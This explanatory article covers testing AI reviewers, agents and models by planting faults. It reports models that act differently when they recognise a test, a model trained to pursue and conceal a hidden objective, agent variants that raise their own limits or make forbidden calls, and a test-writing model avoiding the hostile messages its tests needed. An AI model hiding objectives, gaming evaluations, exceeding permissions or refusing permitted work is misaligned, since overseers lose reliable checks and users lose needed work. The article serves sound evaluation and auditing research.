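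A team could require the reviewer to supply an input that makes the program fail, then run it to rule out invented faults. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that five models often rejected correct code for plausible but unsupported failures. A failing input helps less when the behaviour is real but acceptable. In the study by Shen and colleagues, 18 of the 27 rejections of correct repairs described a real flaw that the official repair also had.

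### Shared blind spots

A reviewer may be most likely to miss the faults that a coding model is most likely to make. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard:

| Tasks | Coding model introduces a fault | Reviewer misses a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 10% |
| Hard | 18% | 50% |
| Average | 10% | 30% |

Undetected faults remain in 4.6% of tasks, the average of 2% × 10% and 18% × 50%. Multiplying the averages instead gives 3%, which is too low because most faults occur on tasks where the reviewer is weak.

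Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that the problem gets worse when the coding model and the reviewer come from the same model family or learned from similar data. A pattern that a model tends to write will also tend to look normal to a related model. Ghanem proposes to measure this with the ratio

miss rate on the coding model's own faults / miss rate on independently planted faults

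In the example, the reviewer misses 46% of the coding model's own faults. If the planted faults are spread evenly over easy and hard tasks, it misses 30% of them, so the ratio of the two miss rates is about 1.5. A ratio of 1 would suggest that the two models fail independently.

The paper reports no measurements. A high ratio may also occur because the coding model's own faults are harder for every reviewer to find. In *RTLReviewBench*, for example, the models missed real faults about three times as often as mechanical ones. A team can check for this by giving the same items to a reviewer from an unrelated model family. If both reviewers have a ratio of 1.5, difficulty is the likely explanation. If the related reviewer has a ratio of 3 and the unrelated one 1.5, a blind spot shared with the coding model is more likely.

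A possible remedy is to use a different model as the reviewer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 programs and documents with five planted errors each, all written by Claude Opus 4.6 according to the study's logs. Two reviews by the same model, each in a new session, found 43% of the errors. One review by that model and one by another company's model found 57%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. The same-model results are also hard to check because Song's records of those reviews lack the model's original output.

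Dong's comparison is no clearer. A stronger model from the same company as the coding model had a defect detection rate 26 percentage points lower than the outside auditor's, but it also flagged only 3% of the correct functions, compared with the auditor's 16%. The lower detection rate could reflect a blind spot shared with the coding model or a general tendency to flag less code.

The generator can also share the reviewer's blind spots. If one model both plants and reviews the faults, the exercise leaves out any fault that the model would never think of. Besides using several generators, a team can add real errors made by its coding model. It can also use tools that don't rely on a language model's judgment, such as a memory-error detector, which catches only certain kinds of fault but doesn't depend on a model's assumptions about what normal code looks like. None of these checks will reveal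 whether the requirement itself is wrong, and Ghanem argues that the people responsible for the system should decide that.

### When the reviewer recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in ordinary work. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of this ability, notes that a model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it treats actions in a simulation as having no consequences. An AI reviewer that detects signs of a planted fault might search harder than usual, so the test would underestimate how often it misses faults in ordinary work.

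The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that models can often tell when they are being tested, and that larger models are better at it. It also cites a 2026 finding that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. This is only partly reassuring, since a model may recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to code review.

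A review exercise can contain clues that it is a test. The code may be a single function with no project around it, half of the items may be defective, or the file names may come from a known benchmark. The most direct remedy is to put planted faults into the reviewer's ordinary queue, in the usual format and at a realistic rate. The team then has to keep a private list of the planted changes and automatically block them from release. This approach is slow because, if one change in 100 contains a planted fault, the team needs 10,000 changes to test 100 faults.

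A quicker check is to ask a separate model to tell exercise items from ordinary changes, much as OpenAI's discriminators looked for altered code. If that model does well, the reviewer could probably do the same. The team can also compare how the reviewer treats correct items in the exercise and correct changes in ordinary work. If the reviewer writes twice as much or raises many more objections during the exercise, the measured error rates probably don't apply to its normal work. The team can also run the exercise twice and tell the reviewer in one run that it is a test. If the miss rate falls sharply in that run, the reviewer's ordinary reviews may be less careful than its test results suggest.

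People also tend to stop checking a system carefully when it is usually right, and Ghanem recommends regularly planting faults to keep human reviewers alert. A miss rate measured while the team is planting faults may not hold after it stops.

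## Can the defective system be an AI agent or model?

A tester can also break the agent and keep the tool working, the reverse of the payment example so far. Much of an agent is text and settings, so a language model can rewrite it much as it rewrites code. Reaching a verdict is harder, because an agent may behave differently each time it runs. A tester can also train a fault into the underlying model, which leaves no altered line to identify as the fault.

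### The parts that a tester can change

An agent is a language model with written instructions, tools it can call, permissions that limit those tools, and a *context*, the text the model receives while it works. Several agents may also pass work to one another. A tester can change any of these parts:

| Part | Change to a payment agent | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | delete the rule that large payments need approval | pays without asking |
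| Tools | make the tool that reports past spending return an error | guesses the amount |
| Permissions | allow the agent to edit the daily limit | raises the limit to get a payment through |
| Context | cut off the older half of the conversation | pays the same bill twice |
| Underlying model | switch to a smaller model | misreads an invoice |
| Coordination | remove the handoff to a fraud-checking agent | suspicious invoices skip the check |

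*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) lists twelve such changes for single agents. Four alter the instructions, three alter the list of tools, two replace the model, and three shorten, shuffle or pad the context. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) lists fourteen for groups of agents. These cover which agent passes work to which, which tools each agent may use, and each agent's instructions.

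Some of these changes aren't faults. One of Bhardwaj's changes replaces a word in the instructions with a synonym, such as "summarize" with "condense", and a good agent should behave the same way. Replacing the model may even improve the agent's work. As with ordinary programs, the tester has to show that the behaviour changed and that the new behaviour is wrong.

### Why one failed run proves little

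An agent that fails a test may pass it when given the same input again, whereas an ordinary program will usually fail again, because language models normally generate text partly at random. The original agent may also fail occasionally, so a variant counts as defective only if it fails more often than the original.

Suppose a tester gives three versions of the payment agent the same task 100 times each:

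| Version | Runs that exceeded the limit |
|---|---|
| Original | 2 |
| Variant A | 5 |
| Variant B | 20 |

Variant B is almost certainly worse than the original, but variant A may not be. If two identical agents had seven failures between them in 200 runs, the failures would split at least as unevenly as 2 and 5 about 44% of the time.

The number of runs needed depends mostly on the size of the difference. If the original fails at rate *p*₀ and the variant at rate *p*₁, a formula in Bhardwaj's paper gives the number of runs of each version as about

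8.6 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

The factor 8.6 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing a real difference. Distinguishing a 5% failure rate from a 2% rate takes about 640 runs of each version, while distinguishing 20% from 2% takes about 50.

Bhardwaj therefore adds a third verdict, *inconclusive*, to pass and fail. Suppose an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time, and it succeeds in 90% of its test runs. After 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 79% to 96%, so the agent might still be below the standard. After 200 runs the interval is about 85% to 93%, and the agent passes.

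A tester can use fewer runs by checking the evidence after each one and stopping once it is strong enough, a method Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. With the same error risks as before, telling a 90% success rate from an 80% one takes a little over 50 runs on average with this method, compared with about 100 if the tester fixes the number in advance.

Rare failures still take many runs to detect. If a variant breaks the daily limit once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. When ordinary code enforces the rule, the tester can test that code directly. For example, to find out whether a variant can edit the daily limit, the tester can send that request straight to the tool under the agent's account. If the request succeeds once, the variant can edit the limit, even if the agent would rarely try.

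### A mutation score for random systems

Bhardwaj also redefines what it means to kill a variant. A test suite kills a variant of an agent if, on at least one test, any of three things happens:

- The verdict changes, for example from pass to fail.
- The success rate changes by more than a set amount, and the change is statistically significant.
- The pattern of behaviour changes significantly, for example because the agent takes more steps or uses different tools.

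The first two rules are close to the usual meaning of a kill. The third is much broader, because an agent can reach the same correct result in a different way. In one of Bhardwaj's experiments, a statistical comparison of behaviour patterns detected changes 86% of the time, but every agent's success rate stayed at 100%, so none of the detected changes was a failure. A tester who used the third rule alone would credit a suite for detecting harmless changes.

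Equivalent variants are also hard to identify, since no number of runs can prove that two nondeterministic systems behave identically. Bhardwaj presumes a variant is equivalent if a fixed number of runs shows no significant difference from the original. This also removes variants with subtle faults, so the score will look too good.

The paper reports 7,605 agent runs but no mutation scores, and it describes experiments with deliberately introduced faults as in preparation. It proves a lower bound on the chance that a test suite with a given mutation score will detect a real fault. The proof assumes the coupling effect, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that nobody has tested at scale whether the effect holds for changes to prompts and tools.

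### Writing a faulty prompt on purpose

Rehan (2026), in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, measured actual scores. TDAD is a method for developing an agent's prompt by testing it, and it uses faulty prompts to find out whether the tests are any good. One of the agents in the trial handles customer service and must verify a customer's identity before it cancels an order. The process has six steps:

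1. An engineer writes a specification with the agent's tools, its rules, and five to seven faults that the tests should catch, such as skipping the identity check.
2. A coding agent turns the specification into tests. Some are visible during development and the others stay hidden.
3. A second coding agent edits the prompt until it passes all the visible tests.
4. A third coding agent, which never sees the tests, receives the finished prompt and one fault from the list. It writes a version of the prompt that has the fault but still looks plausible.
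5. An *activation probe* checks that the fault has taken effect. For the identity check, it can request a cancellation and look in the record of tool calls for one made without verification. If the probe finds no change after five attempts, TDAD drops the fault from the score.
6. The visible tests run on the faulty prompt. If at least one fails, they have caught the fault.

Each fault on the list breaks a written rule, so a successful probe is evidence both that the agent's behaviour changed and that the new behaviour is wrong. The probe tests what the agent does rather than the wording of its prompt. This matters because a model may follow a rule by default even after someone has deleted it from the instructions. About 87% of the faults took effect.

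Rehan tried the method three times on each of four agents, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role. In 11 of the 12 attempts, the second coding agent produced a prompt that passed the visible tests. The tests then caught most of the faults:

| Agent | Mutation score | Fault that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 100% | none |
| Data analysis | 94% | inventing numbers, in one of three attempts |
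| Incident response | 86% | skipping the official instructions, in both successful attempts |
| Expense approval | 100% | none |

Rehan then repeated the process with revised specifications. The new tests caught every fault, but only 7 of the 12 attempts produced a working prompt. The process typically cost two or three dollars per specification.

The high scores are weaker evidence than they look. The agent that writes the tests receives the specification, which lists the faults, so it may have written tests for the same faults used to grade them. There are also so few faults per agent that missing one lowers the score by 14 to 20 points. Rehan points out that some of the faults TDAD dropped may have been real ones that the probe failed to trigger.

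Randomness could inflate the scores further. Rehan recommends running each test 10 to 50 times but didn't do so in this trial. The customer-service agent had about 47 visible tests. If each had a 1% chance of failing at random, at least one would fail 38% of the time on a prompt with no fault, and TDAD would count that as a caught fault.

The test-writing model also avoided writing truly hostile or profane messages, even where a test of abuse detection needed them, and the scores don't reflect this. Rehan concludes that people still have to supply those messages.

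### Faults in how agents work together

A group of agents can fail even if each one does its own job well. Kahani and Bagherzadeh give the example of a customer-service system with three agents. The first receives every request and passes it on, the second answers common questions, and the third changes seat bookings. A restriction stops the second agent from changing seats. If a developer accidentally lifts that restriction, customers still get correct answers, so a test that checks only the answers will pass.

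The researchers made 1,084 variants of ten such systems and ran them with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. They ran each test three times on each version. A test killed a variant if at least two of the three runs on that variant differed from what the original usually did.

They compared three kinds of test suite, each a simplified imitation of a common practice. One covers the agents closest to the starting point, as a developer's quick check might. Another checks that each agent can be reached and can use one of its tools, and the last is a random tenth of all possible tests. The table shows how often each suite noticed a change in which agents and tools the system used, and how often it caught a variant making a tool call that the original forbids:

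| Test suite | Changes in coordination (983 variants) | Forbidden tool calls (177 variants) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's quick check | 72% | 56% |
| One task per agent | 56% | 50% |
| Random tenth | 49% | 40% |

Even the best suite missed 44% of the variants that could make a forbidden call. Ordinary tests request permitted actions, and an agent seldom takes a forbidden one unprompted. A test has to request the forbidden action to catch a lifted restriction reliably. For the payment agent, that means asking it to raise its own limit and checking that the request fails.

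When a variant cleared one agent's instructions, the suites detected a change in the outcome or the sequence of steps only 27% to 38% of the time. The lowest detection rates, 19% to 28%, were for variants that removed a restriction without granting permission. But according to the paper, the agent still couldn't call the tool in those variants, so many of them may be harmless. The figures for forbidden calls are better evidence of a dangerous gap.

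The paper also states that high coverage (the share of agents, tools, restrictions and handoffs that the tests exercise) doesn't imply a high mutation score. This is true of ordinary programs, as the payment tool's first two tests showed, but the experiment doesn't establish it for agents. The paper gives no coverage figures for the three suites. A fourth suite, with full coverage, caught 100% of the variants, but only because the researchers excluded any variant that its tests couldn't expose.

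Majority voting reduces random kills but does not eliminate them. Suppose an unchanged agent departs from its usual behaviour in 10% of runs. It will do so in at least two of three runs about 2.8% of the time, so ten tests would wrongly kill an unchanged copy about 25% of the time. A tester can measure the rate of false kills by running an exact copy of the original as if it were a variant, and use that rate to decide how much to discount the score.

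### Corrupting one step of a successful run

When a group of agents fails, somebody has to work out which agent made the decisive mistake. The final answer may be wrong because of a bad search twenty steps earlier. A model could learn to find such mistakes from labelled examples, but labelling failed runs by hand is slow. Who&When, a widely used collection, has only 184 labelled runs.

Two projects created labelled failures from successful runs. In one, *Aegis* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a language model sabotaged chosen agents by altering what an agent was told or replacing its output. The sabotage followed 14 kinds of error that earlier researchers had found in over 150 real failures. If the run then failed, the researchers kept it and labelled the sabotaged agents as the cause. They collected 9,533 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. To make sure the sabotage was responsible,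 they set the agents' temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness.

They then trained models to name the faulty agents and tested them on new sabotaged runs and on Who&When's failures, which nobody had planted. The table gives F1 scores before and after training:

| Model and training method | Sabotaged runs | Who&When |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, imitating correct answers | 36% → 77% | 50% → 51% |
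| Qwen2.5-14B, reinforcement learning | 36% → 50% | 50% → 54% |
| Qwen3-8B, imitating correct answers | 21% → 65% | 28% → 45% |
| Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning | 21% → 46% | 28% → 51% |

For the larger model, imitation more than doubled the score on sabotaged runs but barely changed it on real failures. The smaller model started much lower and improved on both. For both models, reinforcement learning helped less than imitation on sabotaged runs and more on real failures. Longer imitation training kept raising the score on sabotaged runs, but the score on real failures began to fall after two passes through the data. Kong and colleagues think the model had started to learn the style of the synthetic data. None of the trained models beat Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 56% on Who&When without this training.

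Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*AgenTracer*, 2025) corrupted one step of an agent run at a time and kept the run if it then failed. They also labelled runs that had failed naturally. A model with access to the correct answer went through each of these runs from the beginning and corrected one step at a time, letting the agents continue after each correction. They labelled the first step whose correction made the run succeed as the decisive mistake. Together the two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled runs.

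The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on these runs and tested whether it could name the exact step in Who&When. The ranges cover tests with and without access to the correct answer:

| Model | Systems designed by hand | Systems generated automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 2–3% | 4–6% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 21% | 37–43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17–19% | 39–41% |

The trained model roughly matched a much larger one, and its gains carried over to naturally occurring failures. But the training data also included such failures, so the results don't show how much the corrupted runs contributed. Even after training, the model named the wrong step in most cases.

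Transfer may be weak partly because of where the mistakes occur. Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*, found that the decisive mistake in Who&When tends to come early in the run. But they chose which step to corrupt in their own runs at random, as Zhang and colleagues had done. A model trained on such data doesn't learn that early steps are more likely to contain the decisive mistake.

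A tester can correct the positions of the mistakes by choosing corrupted runs with a realistic mix of early and late ones. Feng and colleagues did this, but their results on corrupted runs still differed from their results on Who&When. Their method marks a continuous stretch of the run that has an 80% chance of containing the decisive mistake and rules out the rest. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the best version ruled out 31% of the steps in Who&When, compared with 64% to 71% in corrupted runs selected for early mistakes. The corrupted runs were attempts at school mathematics problems, so easier tasks may explain part of the difference.

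### Models trained to be defective

All of these variants leave the underlying model unchanged. To test whether it could detect a model with bad aims, a team needs a model that has them. OpenAI's 2023 announcement *Introducing Superalignment* proposed to test its alignment methods by "deliberately training misaligned models" and checking that the methods detected the worst kinds of misalignment. As with planted bugs, a clean result from a safety check is weak evidence of safety if nobody has seen the check catch anything.

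Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the hidden objective of pleasing *reward models*, the models that score answers during reinforcement learning. They built it in stages:

1. A language model wrote documents about a fictional discovery that reward models have 52 biases, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. The researchers trained the target model on these documents.
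2. They trained it to exploit some of the biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong.
3. They trained it not to reveal the objective when asked.

The researchers then had to confirm the defect, because a model that adds chocolate to recipes might just have learned a habit. They left some biases out of the second stage and tested whether the model exploited those too. It did, although it had encountered them only in the documents. This is evidence that the model had learned a general aim and was applying it to new cases.

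Four teams then audited the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, writing prompts meant to make the model reveal its objective, and using *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, while the successful teams also had its weights and training data.

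The audit showed that people can find a hidden objective without knowing anything about it in advance. It can't provide a miss rate, because all four teams examined the same model. The comparison between teams is also limited, because the team with the least access may also have differed in skill or luck. The search may have been easier than a real one because the training data contained documents that described the biases in plain words. A model that picked up a bad objective by accident might have been trained on no such documents.

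Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later reproduced the hidden objective in Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). Outside researchers can therefore try methods that need full access to a model, which Anthropic doesn't offer for its own models. But the objective is now public, so a team that wants a blind audit would have to train a model to have a different, secret objective.

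### How a trained defect differs from an infilled one

A fault infilled into code has a known location, so the tester can compare the two versions line by line and remove the fault by restoring the original text. Training spreads a defect over a very large number of weights, with no single faulty weight for an auditor to point to. The tester therefore has to judge the auditor's description of the model's objective. If the model tries to please reward models, for example, "It flatters people" might be partly right, so the tester should decide before the audit how close an answer must be to count as correct.

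The defect is also harder to confirm. One failing input proves that the payment-only rule is wrong, but the tester has to infer a model's objective from its behaviour in many different situations, with repeated runs in each, because one strange recipe doesn't prove it. If the model has learned to hide the objective, it may behave normally in a test even though the training worked. The training may also have had unintended effects, as when training on insecure code made models broadly misaligned. An auditor who reports a problem that isn't on the tester's list may therefore be right.

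As in a code-review exercise, the auditors should also examine a sound version so that the tester can count false alarms. This model should have the same amount of further training as the defective one, on documents in the same style, but no hidden objective.

The largest doubt is whether planted objectives are realistic. Developers who plant an objective choose one they can describe, teach and check. An objective that arises by itself might develop gradually, apply only in some situations, or fit no short description. It might also be harder to separate from the model's useful abilities than one added at the end of training. A method that finds planted objectives could therefore miss those that arise by themselves.

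With program bugs, a team can check this by testing the same reviewers on real faults. Few models are known to have real hidden objectives, but a developer will usually have earlier versions of its own models that it rejected for misbehaving. It could give these and the deliberately trained models to auditors who don't know what went wrong, and compare how often they find each kind of problem.
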